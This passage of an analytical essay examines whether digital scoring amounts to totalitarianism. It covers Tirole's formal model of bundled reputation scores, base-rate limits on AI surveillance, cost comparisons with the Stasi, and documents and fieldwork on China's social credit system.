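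Even if the durability argument succeeded completely, it would not show that the lasting regime is totalitarian. An ordinary dictatorship could also use automation to stay in power for a century while leaving churches, football clubs and private opinions alone.

### Has the word been stretched too far?

The main objection to talk of digital totalitarianism is that it misapplies the word "totalitarianism". A credit bureau has no ruling party, ideology, mass movement or secret police, and a welfare agency in a democracy has at most a monopoly over one benefit. Calling them totalitarian is a mistake. If a bank's credit department counts as totalitarian, the word no longer distinguishes Stalin's Soviet Union from a democracy such as Belgium.

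Theorists have stretched the word "totalitarian" before. In the 2000s the American political theorist Sheldon Wolin proposed that a form of totalitarianism unlike the classical one could grow out of a strong democracy instead of a failed one. The blog post *Inverted Totalitarianism* (2008) quotes his thesis at length. One can defend this broader use as a warning, because people who wait for every classical trait to appear will recognise the danger too late, and new technology may achieve by other means what terror achieved in the 1930s. But if both the means and the aim differ, little remains of the original idea except that the system is large and harmful.

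The objection affects fewer arguments than one might expect. Zuboff agrees with it, which is why she coined another term. Smuha, Lazar and Hamilton do not base their cases on the label "totalitarian". The durability argument applies the label to a possible future state that would have the classical traits. Diamond's argument is more vulnerable, but his example is China, which has a ruling party and an official ideology. The objection shows only that his argument would have to rest on the party and ideology, with scoring as one of their tools. The remaining difficulty is terror, which matters only to those who agree with Arendt, against Linz, that totalitarianism requires it.

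Critics who defend the strict definition also sometimes wrongly conclude that if a system is not totalitarian, it is not so serious. A system that is far from totalitarian can still take away a family's income without a hearing, and it would fail Lazar's standards just as clearly.

### Where the arguments depend on facts

Definitions can settle some of these disputes. A private credit score is not totalitarian in Arendt's sense, whatever fieldwork finds. A low error rate and a benign purpose do not make a system legitimate in Lazar's view, or harmless in Pettit's, if the people it scores cannot hold anyone accountable.

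Each argument also depends on an empirical premise. Diamond's assumes that the state actually combines records from many areas of life, rather than just planning to. Zuboff's assumes that the steering works. Lazar notes that persuasive technology may barely affect any one person and still shift a large population, so the effect could be real but very hard to see in individual cases. Smuha's argument assumes that courts and parliaments fail to check automated decisions more often than they failed to check human ones, so testing it requires a comparison with the old system, not an ideal one. The durability argument assumes that police forces and ministries rely on fewer people after they automate, and that those people were a real restraint before.

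*How Authoritarianism Transforms* makes the broadest claim of this kind. It identifies seven core areas in which digital tools change the politics of dictatorship, and concludes that together these changes significantly alter its nature. Many changes of degree might add up to a change in kind, but the claim is harder to assess because theorists have not agreed on how much change is enough.

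## Formal models of control by score

Many small changes may add up to a new kind of rule, depending partly on how they work together. A formal model describes this interaction precisely enough to check it. The modeller states what people want, what they know and what the ruler can do, then works out how they would behave. A model can show what a ruler would need before a score could serve as a tool of control, though not that a government actually uses scores this way. Some of the requirements are awkward for a dictator.

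### A score as a public reputation

The most directly relevant model is in *Digital Dystopia* (2021) by Jean Tirole, a Nobel laureate in economics at the Toulouse School of Economics. Tirole describes the paper as an exercise in "(social) science fiction". He thinks it is worth knowing how scoring could produce a dystopia, but doesn't claim that it already has.

The model begins without any politics. Each person decides whether to behave well towards others, for instance by repaying a debt or driving carefully. Good behaviour costs her c and brings other people a benefit e. How much she cares about others is a number v between 0 and 1, which only she knows. She would also like people to think that her v is high. Her payoff is

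(v × e − c) × a + µ × (reputation among people who know her) + ν × (reputation among strangers)

Here a is 1 if she behaves well and 0 if she doesn't, and her reputation is other people's best estimate of v. People who know her see what she does, while strangers see only her public score, which Tirole treats as either good or bad, like a blacklist. The weights µ and ν measure how much she cares about each audience.

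Suppose that c, e and ν all equal 1, that everyone deals only with strangers, and that v is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without a score nobody behaves well, because the cost of 1 exceeds v × e. Once the government publishes scores, everyone with v above 0.5 behaves well. The average v is then 0.75 among people with good scores and 0.25 among the rest, so a good score improves a person's reputation by 0.5. For someone whose v is 0.5, that gain plus her own concern for others, also worth 0.5, equals the cost.

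An honest score therefore does some good. But Tirole cautions that when the benefit to others is small, people put too much effort into looking good, as when they send birthday wishes on Facebook to people they hardly know. The rest of his analysis concerns conduct that matters a lot to others, the case most favourable to scoring.

### Adding political obedience

In the full model each person also decides whether to comply with the government, by keeping quiet, attending the right events or reading the right books. Compliance has a psychological cost, θ, which is high for committed opponents and can even be negative for enthusiasts. Tirole assumes that people care about their partners' reliability and not about their politics. The ruler cares about both:

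ruler's payoff = citizens' welfare + γ × share of citizens who comply

The number γ measures how autocratic the ruler is. A ruler with γ = 0 wants only what is good for the citizens.

If the government publishes people's conduct and politics separately, strangers look only at the conduct, and only people who don't mind political obedience comply. The ruler can instead bundle political obedience and ordinary good conduct into one score, so that people who care about their reputation for good conduct must also obey politically.

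Suppose a good score is worth 3 to people who behave well anyway, and the burden of compliance is spread evenly from 0 to 10 among them. With separate scores, none of them complies, because compliance is a burden with no benefit. With a bundled score, everyone whose burden is below 3 complies, which is 30% of them. If half of each person's partners already know that person, the score matters only to the other half, so it is worth 1.5 and 15% comply.

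The example fixes the worth of the score at 3, but in Tirole's model that worth depends on what strangers can infer from the score. Suppose 80 people in 100 behave well, 20 never do, and passing for certainly good rather than certainly bad is worth 3. If 30% of the 80 comply, 24 people have good scores and 76 have bad ones, and 56 of those 76 are well-behaved people who did not comply. A stranger who sees a bad score should therefore think its owner is probably well-behaved, so a good score is worth only about 0.8. Fewer people then comply, which makes a bad score even weaker evidence against its owner. Compliance settles at about 6% of the well-behaved.

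Dissent is a more believable excuse for a bad score when there are many dissenters. In a docile country, where the cost of compliance runs only from 0 to 2.5, universal compliance can sustain itself. Every decent person then has a good score, so a bad score marks its holder as not decent, and avoiding one is worth more than 2.5. But the same country could also settle at about 32% compliance. Tirole reaches a similar conclusion about docility, and finds that bundling benefits the ruler only if committed opponents are few.

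Bundling harms citizens by leading some to act against their convictions. Others refuse, lose any chance of a good score and so have less reason to behave well. If the welfare loss is 2 and compliance rises by 30 percentage points, the ruler gains from bundling only if γ exceeds 2 / 0.3, or about 6.7. In general, a ruler bundles if and only if γ is above some threshold. Tirole also shows that a bundled score can leave everyone better off than no score at all, if it makes strangers treat each other much better. A ruler could then truthfully advertise it as a way to build trust, so a score's popularity is poor evidence that it is harmless.

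In a second version of the model, the score is a weighted sum of good conduct and political compliance rather than all or nothing. A ruler who wants only compliance always gives it some weight. If conduct and political attitudes are unrelated, the best weight on compliance, relative to conduct, is the spread of people's reliability divided by the spread of their distaste for complying. When people differ a lot in reliability, strangers want to know the score, so the ruler can give compliance more weight.

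*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models people as choosing how much dissent to express according to how much they want to dissent, how bold they are and how likely punishment seems. It compares a uniform penalty with one proportional to the dissent. The distinction matters for scores because a uniform penalty such as a blacklist gives people already on it no further reason to hold back, a familiar point about deterrence. A graded score keeps even open critics careful because each further remark loses them points.

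### What bundling depends on

Bundling relies on people's ignorance about one another, so it fails where they know each other well. In a village, neighbours already know whether a woman repays her debts, so they learn nothing they care about from her score. Tirole finds that in a society with only such strong ties, people can behave as they would with separate scores. He considers this result too extreme in practice, since friends see only part of what a person does. He also remarks that the Uyghurs in China have strong ties and would have to give up a lot to comply. In the model, soft control works badly under these conditions, so a government determined to control such a group would probably resort to force.

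Bundling also fails under competition. A lender wants to know whether a borrower repays and doesn't care which meetings she attends. If private firms had the same data as the government, they would sell a score without the politics, and lenders would have no reason to use the official one. Habit may keep them on it anyway, so the ruler doesn't strictly need a monopoly. Being able to switch scores is a different kind of exit from the one in the earlier test. A citizen may have plenty of landlords to choose from and still be under the ruler's control if they all consult the same score.

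In Tirole's model, the ruler needs people to know the scoring rule and has to keep secret only how each person scored on each part. Critics of state scoring, by contrast, usually object that the rules are secret. If the ruler decided scores afterwards as he pleased, he would mark down his opponents however well they had behaved. Strangers would then learn nothing about anyone's reliability from the scores and would stop consulting them, and the ruler would lose his political control. A vague published category such as "spreading fake news" gives him some discretion, provided people learn from experience what it covers.

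This requirement makes the bundled score a better fit for authoritarian than for totalitarian rule. Linz defines authoritarian power as having fairly predictable limits, and a ruler who picks victims unpredictably destroys the value of his own score. People in Tirole's model also keep their opinions, since θ never changes. They comply because it benefits them, much like the bored members of Soviet-bloc organisations. In its linkage, however, the score is closer to totalitarian control, because a person's politics determine whether strangers trust her in everything else.

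### Guilt by association

Tirole then lets the ruler use records of who meets whom. People first choose whether to comply, and their acquaintances can see the choice. Then everyone decides whom to associate with. Anyone who associates with a dissenter gets a bad score, however well she behaves.

Among strangers, the population divides into model citizens, who comply, behave well and cut off every dissenter they know; dissenters, who accept a bad score; and compliers, who also have bad scores but comply so that model citizens will still associate with them. If 90 people in 100 are open to persuasion and half of those would earn a good score under ordinary bundling, 45 comply. Guilt by association can make all 90 comply, if complying is not too burdensome and people value company enough.

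The result is also fragile, because in some of Tirole's examples the same society can settle into either of two very different states. In one, everybody complies because the model citizens would shun anyone who didn't. In the other, everybody dissents, so there are no model citizens to do the shunning, and anyone with a good score would have no friends. Such a policy could therefore backfire completely on the ruler who introduces it.

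In a society with only strong ties, guilt by association fails for the same reason as bundling. Where people have both friends and strangers to consider, Tirole finds that model citizens may drop even close friends who dissent. He compares this with East Germany, where the Stasi used far cruder tools to make people wary of their own families. On the test of reach, a score that includes friendships is therefore much closer to totalitarian control than one that covers only a person's own conduct. Tirole's earlier 2020 draft of *Digital Dystopia* adds that scoring can damage private life even when politics plays no part. As the state rates more kinds of public behaviour, people put their effort into those and treat each other less well where their behaviour isn't rated.

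### Majorities, platforms and churches

The mathematics also applies if the ruler is a democratic majority that disapproves of a minority's religion or sexuality. The compliance choice is then whether members of the minority hide it. If the majority has no dealings with the minority and doesn't care about its welfare, the majority bundles whenever it can.

A private platform can do the same to politicians, who want voters to think well of them. A platform that controls what voters see could report an official's good work only if she also went easy on its taxes or on antitrust enforcement. This works only if voters don't hear about her work from someone else. Booking.com's default ranking of hotels depends partly on whether a hotel pays its commission on time, which matters to Booking.com but hardly at all to guests. Churches did this long before computers. Outsiders can't easily tell whether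 an excommunicated man drank too much or quarrelled with the elders. In one case that reached Pennsylvania's supreme court, a Mennonite church had expelled a man for criticising its policy on expulsions.

Tirole points out that the same equations also describe a benevolent state. If compliance means cutting one's carbon emissions, and neighbours care only whether a person is nice to them, bundling the two into one score can raise welfare. Whether a bundled score is evidence of authoritarian aims therefore depends on what it combines.

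### Searching for rare opponents

Tirole's ruler observes everyone's political choice without error. A real security service has to infer who its opponents are, and they are few. Precision, the share of flagged people who really are opponents, follows from three numbers:

precision = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the opponents' share of the population, s is the share of opponents the system flags, and f is the share of everybody else it flags. Take a country of 10 million people with 10,000 opponents, so that p is 0.1%. A system that flags 90% of opponents and 5% of everybody else produces 9,000 true flags and 499,500 false ones, a precision of 1.8%. The housing agency's system had the same error rates but a precision of 27%, because wrong claims there were 20 times as common as opponents are here. If the system flags only 0.1% of everybody else, false flags fall to 9,990 and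 precision rises to 47%. As a rule of thumb, about half the flags are right when f is about equal to p.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian, concludes from this kind of arithmetic that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". A regime can't identify every opponent without error, but it can get much closer by checking people repeatedly. If everyone flagged in the example takes a second test with the same error rates, the false flags fall to 24,975. After a third test there are 1,249 false flags and 7,290 true ones, so precision is 85%, though the regime now misses 27% of its opponents. This works only if the tests make independent errors, and they often won't. A man whose cousin is a known activist will probably look suspicious in his phone, travel and bank records. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at sorting leads for human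 review and at recognising people the state already suspects.

False flags are also easier to manage if the screening happens once. Two hours of police work on each of the 508,500 flagged people would keep about 580 officers busy for a year. If the system produced as many new flags every week, the work would take about 29,000 officers.

A system with low precision can still deter opposition, because a citizen cares how much safer she is if she keeps quiet. With the error rates above, the system flags 90 in 100 opponents and 5 in 100 others, so staying out of politics cuts her risk of being flagged by 85 percentage points, even though 98% of the flagged are innocent. Selective repression, which punishes opponents and leaves others alone, can therefore work with quite imprecise tools, though it works less well as f rises. Errors do less harm to a ruler who wants everybody frightened, but his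 repression gives people less reason to obey, and no reason if it flags opponents and loyal citizens equally often.

Anastasopoulos thinks people wrongly flagged as threats may turn against the regime. In Gultasli's interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, he describes a system that finds 100 real threats and wrongly flags 100,000 other people, some of whom become threats because of the label. The regime then loosens its threshold for flagging people to calm them and later tightens it again, a cycle he and Lian call "threshold whiplash".

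Whether flagging creates more opponents than it removes depends on the share of wrongly flagged people who turn against the regime, which neither text gives. In the main example, the regime catches 9,000 opponents and wrongly flags 499,500 people. If more than 1.8% of the wrongly flagged turn against it, it ends up with more opponents than before. If f were 0.1%, nine in ten would have to turn, which is hard to imagine. So the argument is strong against a crude system but weakens as f falls. How many people turn also depends on what happens after they are flagged, since few will join the opposition because an official secretly read their messages.

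Their main example is China's Covid-19 health codes, which determined whether people could travel or leave home. Anger at the controls helped cause the protests of November 2022, and the government dropped most restrictions within weeks. But the lockdowns also confined millions of people whom no software had misjudged. In Henan province, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from protesting, which was deliberate abuse, not a statistical error. The case is better evidence that arbitrary control provokes people than that wrong predictions do.

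### The cost of watching

Police states used to need many people to watch the rest. According to the BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files, East Germany's secret police had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by the end of the 1980s. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informers in a country of 16 million. That is one full-time employee for every 176 people, or one for every 57 if informers are counted. These figures slightly overstate the number of watchers, since the informers had other jobs and the full-time staff included a guard regiment. *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the archive's handbook, notes that the Stasi's strict personnel rules applied to everyone from the kitchen help to the minister.

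A language model could now read far more than they did. Suppose that each of the 16 million people produces 10,000 tokens of text a day (tokens are the units in which models process text). That is about 16 pages, more than most people write. LLM Suite (2026), which tracks prices, lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at $0.10 per million input tokens, so reading everything would cost $16,000 a day. A newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, costs three times as much according to Google's price list, or half its usual price for work that can wait. Speech would cost much more. Google's transcription model costs about half a cent a minute, so transcribing an hour of talk per person would cost $4.8 million a day.

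| Way of watching 16 million people | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 10,000 tokens each, at $0.10 per million | $16,000 | $5.8 million |
| The same, at $0.30 per million | $48,000 | $17.5 million |
| Transcribing one hour of speech each | $4.8 million | $1.8 billion |
| 91,015 full-time staff, at an assumed $40,000 a year | $10 million | $3.6 billion |

*From Democracies to Autocracies* describes the fall in the cost and labour of surveillance as dramatic, which is accurate for text, since a model can read it for roughly a six-hundredth of the payroll. The figures leave out the model's written verdicts, but a 50-token note on each person would add only about $320 a day at the cheaper model's rate of $0.40 per million output tokens. A larger omission is the cost of collecting the text, which is low for a government that can demand messages from phone companies and high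 for one that can't. The Stasi also did much more than read, including breaking into flats, intimidating dissidents and running criminal investigations.

That work still needs people. If the model flagged 1% of the population each day, it would produce 160,000 cases daily, nearly two for every full-time Stasi employee, including support staff. Lian's later article, "Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem", summarised on the Journal of Democracy's page on Jie (Jason) Lian, argues that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because the enforcers can disobey. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* points out that even China, which has some of the most advanced tools, relies on neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations. Iran used street cameras to detect women without headscarves, but the cameras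 did not stop huge protests in January 2026, which the regime put down with live ammunition.

A bundled score avoids part of this problem because other citizens do the punishing. A landlord who turns down a low-scoring tenant is not following an order that he could refuse, and a ticket machine that rejects people on a blacklist needs no police officer. Landlords and ticket machines can deny people ordinary goods, but they cannot imprison a crowd.

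### Frightened people give bad data

Monitoring what people write is useful to rulers only if the writing reveals what people think. Rulers want to stop people from airing grievances, because open complaint helps opponents to organise, but they also want to know about the grievances, because hidden anger can bring down a regime without warning. This conflict, known as the dictator's dilemma, predates computers. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, explains that it is why authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials see and accept petitions from the public.

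The political scientist Eddie Yang tested whether machine learning removes the dilemma. As Farrell reports, Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social media site Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. Where people had censored themselves, a model learned little from their posts about what they might say in a crisis, and adding more such posts barely helped. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which Chinese censors did not control, improved accuracy significantly. According to Yang's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), accuracy fell most in times of crisis, when people reveal their true preferences. Yang's 2025 conference paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

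The problem also undermines the base-rate example, which assumed a 90% detection rate. In practice, a security service measures that rate on opponents it already knows. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 opponents speak openly and the other 8,000 pretend to be loyal. The service labels the 2,000 as opponents and mistakes the 8,000 for loyal citizens. A system trained on those labels may find 90% of the open opponents and miss nearly all the others. Its owners will believe that it catches 90% of all opponents, when the true figure could be as low as 18%. Officials make the labels less accurate too. Anastasopoulos says that regional leaders in China play down signs of unrest because Beijing rewards them for stability.

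Newer technology has probably weakened Yang's result for censorship. General-purpose language models are trained on enormous amounts of uncensored text, so a censor who starts with one already has much of what the Twitter posts supplied. But a ruler still can't use these models to find out which of the people praising him are lying. The dilemma also doesn't affect every score. Unpaid fines, train journeys and phone contacts are recorded, and a ruler who wants obedience on a few points can reward or punish them without knowing anyone's opinions.

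A totalitarian ruler is worse off here than an authoritarian one. He demands enthusiasm from everybody and gets it, so he learns nothing from it. An authoritarian ruler who tolerates grumbling and petitions keeps some of the information that his software needs. One reader replied to Farrell that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially good data on what people think, which is a fair objection to any prediction of collapse. But the Stasi, with its 189,000 informers, did not foresee the revolution of 1989, and Yang's finding about crises suggests that software trained on the posts of frightened people would be least reliable at such a moment.

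## Documents and fieldwork on China's social credit system

Chinese officials use the term "social credit system" for a collection of blacklists, company ratings, loan records and small city schemes, which different bodies run under different rules. Parts of it are harsh, but it does not include a score for every citizen, contrary to what many people outside China believe. It therefore differs from Tirole's model, in which a ruler gives each citizen one public score that strangers consult before they deal with her.

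### What the system consists of

The system began in the early 2000s as an attempt to reduce loan defaults. *From Datafication to Data State* (2021) describes how officials then broadened the meaning of "credit" in stages. They applied the word first to keeping contracts, and from 2007 to honest trading, so a firm that sold counterfeit goods or evaded tax had bad credit. A planning outline for 2014 to 2020 added conduct that harms the environment, public safety or social security. No national policy document defined the word during this period.

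Local legislators have written their own definitions of social credit. In June 2026 the city of Chaoyang, in north-eastern China, passed a social credit regulation, 朝阳市人大常委会's *朝阳市社会信用条例* (2026). It defines social credit as the degree to which people and organisations act in good faith, meet their legal duties and honour their agreements. The system built around this idea has four main parts.

| Part | Who runs it | Whom it covers | Effect of a bad record |
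|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklists | Courts and ministries | People and firms that defy a judgment or seriously break the rules of a sector | Public naming, and bans on certain purchases, jobs or licences |
| Company ratings | Tax, customs and many other authorities | Firms | More inspections, restricted approvals, no government contracts |
| Credit reports | The central bank | Borrowers | Difficulty in getting a loan |
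| Local points schemes | City governments | Residents, now mostly volunteers | Fewer rewards, and in the past some penalties |

The credit reports are the part most familiar to foreigners. The central bank's Credit Reference Center has issued them since 2006. They cover loans and repayments, but also unpaid court judgments, official penalties and utility bills. According to *From Datafication to Data State*, the centre also developed a scoring model in 2014 that resembles FICO, the usual American credit score, and commercial banks have adopted or considered it. A Chinese borrower may therefore have a score that a bank uses to decide on a loan.

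The records on companies are more extensive. CMS (2026), a law firm's guide for foreign businesses, explains that the tax authorities grade companies A, B, M, C or D, while customs sorts them into three classes. Authorities also keep "redlists" of well-behaved firms, close-watch lists and blacklists. A company blacklisted by customs also loses its place on the tax authority's redlist. As of April 2026, there was no single total score for companies.

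### The national score

Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale Law School who founded the website China Law Translate, did much to correct the belief in a national score. He had translated many of the government's directives and local regulations, and in a 2018 interview with China Law & Policy, *What’s the T on China’s Social Credit System?*, he explained that there was no "score". Brookings' *China’s Orwellian social credit score isn’t real* came to the same conclusion, with the reservation "at least not yet". Brussee was the most categorical, writing in *China’s social credit score*, an essay for the German research institute MERICS, that such a score "simply does not exist".

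A secret score could exist without appearing in the published rules. But it could not do what people fear, because landlords, employers and ticket offices would have to see it to act on it.

The belief had some basis. In late 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would "explore" a system for managing personal integrity scores. The e-commerce company Alibaba scored its customers through a scheme called Sesame Credit, though the central bank eventually refused it a credit licence. By 2018 more than 30 local governments had started pilots, according to *The Global Age of Algorithm*. Foreign commentators apparently merged these into one system. Brussee quotes a claim that anyone whose score drops to 950 goes to re-education.

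Rongcheng, a small coastal city in Shandong province, had one of the best-known pilots, which took points off residents for littering or jaywalking. Other cities went further, at least on paper. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government and for comments online, which comes close to Tirole's model, where political obedience and good conduct are bundled together. Suzhou planned to penalise people who cheated in online games or missed reservations.

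Critics inside China, including some in the official media, objected that these schemes unlawfully restricted people's legal rights or tracked behaviour unrelated to credit. By 2019 the central authorities had ruled that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens, and that only formal legal documents could justify a penalty. Rongcheng revised its rules in 2021. Residents now have to apply to join, and the city can reward but not penalise them. Brussee compares the surviving schemes to airline loyalty programmes and notes that few people use them.

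He also thinks Beijing is unlikely to try again. Most people behave well enough for the government, and it already has covert tools for suppressing the dissidents it worries about, so rating everybody would waste effort. I agree about the effort, but a government that wanted to change everyone's habits would weigh it differently, and the 2016 announcement suggests that some officials once did.

### One debtor and the court blacklist

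The best-documented penalties come from the Supreme People's Court, which in 2013 launched an online blacklist of people who refuse to comply with court rulings. If a borrower doesn't repay a loan as a court has ordered, the lender can ask the court to enforce the judgment. The court then looks for the borrower's assets and can blacklist him if it decides that he is able to pay but refuses. Anyone can look up his name and part of his identity number on the list. The Supreme People's Court has arranged with transport authorities and financial institutions to stop listed people from buying plane tickets, high-speed rail tickets and luxury goods.

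*Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) describes a debtor surnamed Gu in Jiangsu province, whom a court had barred from this kind of spending. Gu still bought plane and high-speed rail tickets and made 25 trips abroad, including to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. He also went to expensive massage parlours and gave large sums to video game streamers, spending 300,000 yuan (about $43,000) in all. Because the court had frozen his bank account, he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to his WeChat account and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. The supposedly automatic ban did not stop him from flying, and the court eventually convicted him of the crime of refusing to comply with its verdict.

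Gu was convicted, but most debtors face no prosecution. Courts convicted 4,461 people of this offence in 2025. That year they also added 2.34 million entries to the blacklist and removed 2.67 million through "credit repair", the official term for restoring a person's standing. These figures come from *最高法:保持对失信行为高压态势 去年追究拒不执行判决、裁定罪4461人* (奚 2026), a report by the state broadcaster. The Supreme People's Court counts 18.85 million debtors in total who have met their obligations because of the pressure. The usual way off the list is thus to pay, though the court says it also wants to let "honest but unfortunate" debtors who cannot pay return to normal economic life.

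The 2.34 million entries equal about one for every 600 people in China, but the share of people listed is smaller, since some entries concern companies and one debtor can appear more than once. The courts made 2.457 million new entries in 2024, already fewer than the year before, according to the financial news site 智通財經 (2025). The number fell by another 4.8% in 2025, and a data release from the Supreme People's Court shows a further drop of 1.04% in the first three quarters of 2026 (最高人民法院, 2026).

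Shao Changmao, an enforcement official at the court, called the decline a "positive signal" that the penalties work. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the 2026 data show that new enforcement cases rose by 10.17% while new blacklistings fell, so courts listed about a tenth fewer people per case. If debtors had become more reliable, creditors should have needed the courts less. More likely, judges have become more sparing with the blacklist. The court says it now distinguishes strictly between people who won't pay and people who can't.

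### New rules since 2025

Since 2025 the central government has tried to make the system more uniform. In March 2025 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines, *关于健全社会信用体系的意见*. They call for one set of rules covering every kind of organisation and person, and for "deep integration" of social credit with all parts of economic and social development. They also require rewards and punishments to be reasonable and lawful. The rules apply to government departments too, which can lose access to certain public funds if they break promises to investors.

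Two national lists limit what officials may do. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that leads much of the work, explains the first in 国家发展改革委's *关于《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）》的说明* (2025). The first list names 13 categories of information, such as court judgments and professional qualifications, and public bodies may not put anything else into credit records unless a law or central policy allows it. The second list contains 14 penalties and measures. 国家发展改革委's *关于《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）》的说明* (2025) explains that some take away rights by restricting a person's job, spending, schooling or travel abroad. Others only withhold favours such as subsidies and awards, and a few are for private bodies to apply. GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026) reported that the agency issued new editions in April 2026 with the same totals.

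Rules on credit repair took effect on 1 April 2026. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* explains that they sort bad records by severity. A company that receives a small fine has a public record for at most three months, and sometimes has none. A large fine stays public for between three months and a year, and a revoked licence for between one and three years. After the minimum period, a company that has put the matter right and signed a public commitment can apply for repair through the government website Credit China. The site forwards the application to the authority that made the record, and the company should have an answer within ten working days, or twenty in a complicated case. A company that lies in its application gets a new public record lasting three years.

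It is less clear what happens to the old record. According to CMS, the operators of credit platforms must stop using and sharing it. But 经济日报's *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, says that repair never deletes history and only changes a record's status from "unrepaired" to "repaired". Both could be true if the file stays in the database after the public page disappears. The central bank was more generous once. Caixin's *The Economic Logic Behind China’s Credit Amnesty* (2025) describes its decision to remove overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan from its database if they dated from 2020 to 2025 and the borrower repaid them by the end of March 2026.

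The government is moving towards something like a total score for firms, though it has not given citizens one. *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (Backer, 2026) reproduces a State Council plan of 29 March 2026 with an English translation. Under it, the planning agency will rate each enterprise's overall compliance, normally from A to D and at least once a year. Ministries will feed the result into their own ratings, and a company with a D overall cannot get an A in its own sector. The plan encourages banks to use the ratings when they set interest rates, and online platforms to act jointly against untrustworthy sellers. Brussee doubts that such scores are very informative, since Alibaba had the highest possible rating in Zhejiang province despite its monopolistic behaviour.

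From 1 October 2026, the National Financial Regulatory Administration can put severe violators on a new financial blacklist for three years, according to Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026). *金融监管总局规范金融领域严重失信主体名单管理* (张 and 李, 2026) gives three grounds for listing, which are receiving a severe penalty such as a lifetime ban from banking, committing any of six kinds of misconduct that seriously disrupt the market, and refusing to obey the regulator's decision despite being able to. The regulator must give notice and hear a defence before it lists anyone, and a listed person can apply for early removal after a year.

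None of these rules rests on a national social credit law. The government published a draft in November 2022, which includes fines for officials who misuse the system and a five-year limit on keeping most official decisions in a company's record, but no unified score. NPC Observer, a site that tracks China's legislature, listed the law as "not yet enacted" in January 2026 on its page *Social Credit System Development Law* (2026), and CMS knew of no progress by April. 人民日报's *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026) lists all the bills for the legislature's August session, and the social credit law is not among them. The law still seems to be a draft, which is one reason cities such as Chaoyang keep passing their own regulations.

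### Rules on paper and practice in offices

Official documents are good evidence of what the centre wants and what an official may lawfully do. Prohibitions can also be evidence of what officials actually do, because governments seldom forbid things that nobody does. The 2026 plan for rating enterprises bars local authorities from using ratings to keep out competitors or to reduce the public services that firms are entitled to. It also orders ministries to clear away unauthorised local ratings by the end of 2026, so such ratings presumably exist. The Supreme People's Court likewise admitted in March 2026 that irregular enforcement was a rather prominent problem in some areas, and began a three-year campaign covering 27 steps of the enforcement process.

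Documents are poor evidence of how often something happens. Several pilots that alarmed foreign readers never got beyond a plan. Documents can also understate coercion, since a city can announce that its scheme is voluntary while a neighbourhood office keeps pressing people to join. Statistics need similar care when they come from the body whose work they measure. The 18.85 million debtors who paid "under pressure" must include some who would have paid anyway, and the court offers no comparison group.

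Research on how offices work shows a much less impressive system than the plans describe. MERICS's *China’s Social Credit System in 2021* (2021) found that "digital" could mean anything from big-data analysis to turning paper forms into electronic ones and uploading spreadsheets. MERICS (2023) described social credit as the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring projects, and reliant on human work. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, attributes the unevenness to local experiments and rivalry between agencies. Backer expects automated analysis to play a critical part in the new company ratings, so these findings may soon be out of date for companies.

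### Comprehensive control or ordinary regulation

The case for seeing social credit as comprehensive control rests mainly on how it links separate areas of control. Under what officials call combined punishment, many authorities act against the same person at once, so a man who ignores a judgment about a single debt can't fly. Dong Ximiao, an economist interviewed about the financial blacklist by 倪 (2026) in *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台 金融信用监管闭环加快形成*, approvingly summed up its principle as "untrustworthy in one place, restricted everywhere". *From Datafication to Data State* adds that the party has tied social credit to its "core socialist values" and that the government has asked for "integrity dossiers" on students. It concludes that if lending, law enforcement and moral assessment ever merge, China could become a "data state" that monitors and controls its citizens comprehensively.

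That conclusion is conditional, and its evidence ends in 2020. Since then, the government has scaled back the scoring of people's morals by stopping cities from using points to punish residents and by limiting what may enter a record. But it has continued to link databases, especially those on companies.

On the other reading, this is an authoritarian state enforcing debts and regulations with the tools it has. Most of the system concerns firms, and the largest blacklist concerns people who have lost a lawsuit. *The Global Age of Algorithm* points out that shaming debtors isn't unique to China. Lenddo, a Hong Kong lender, told borrowers' Facebook friends when they missed a payment. I think this reading is closer to the facts for the great majority of Chinese people, who are on no blacklist and may never look at a points scheme.

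The legal triggers protect people less than they would in a country with independent courts. Daum observes in *Untrustworthy* that China has no such courts to check the police, and no free press to draw attention to abuses. A journalist who loses a libel case to an official and refuses to apologise has defied a judgment, so a court could lawfully blacklist her. Objections don't help much. A company that disputes its rating must complain to the department that gave it, and one that complains through Credit China gets only a check for errors and omissions. MERICS saw an acute risk that "credit" would become an arbitrary term with disproportionate punishments attached.

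The answers to the five questions are mixed. Reach is wide for people on the court blacklist and slight for nearly everyone else. Linkage and appeal look worst. Some exit is possible, since the travel ban doesn't cover ordinary trains and Gu managed to spend money through his relatives' accounts. Aim is the hardest to judge. Dong hopes the financial blacklist will move businesses from not daring to break trust to not wanting to. That sounds like an ambition to remake people, but a tax inspector in any country might hope for the same. The penalties mostly end when a debtor pays or a firm corrects its breach, whatever either of them believes.

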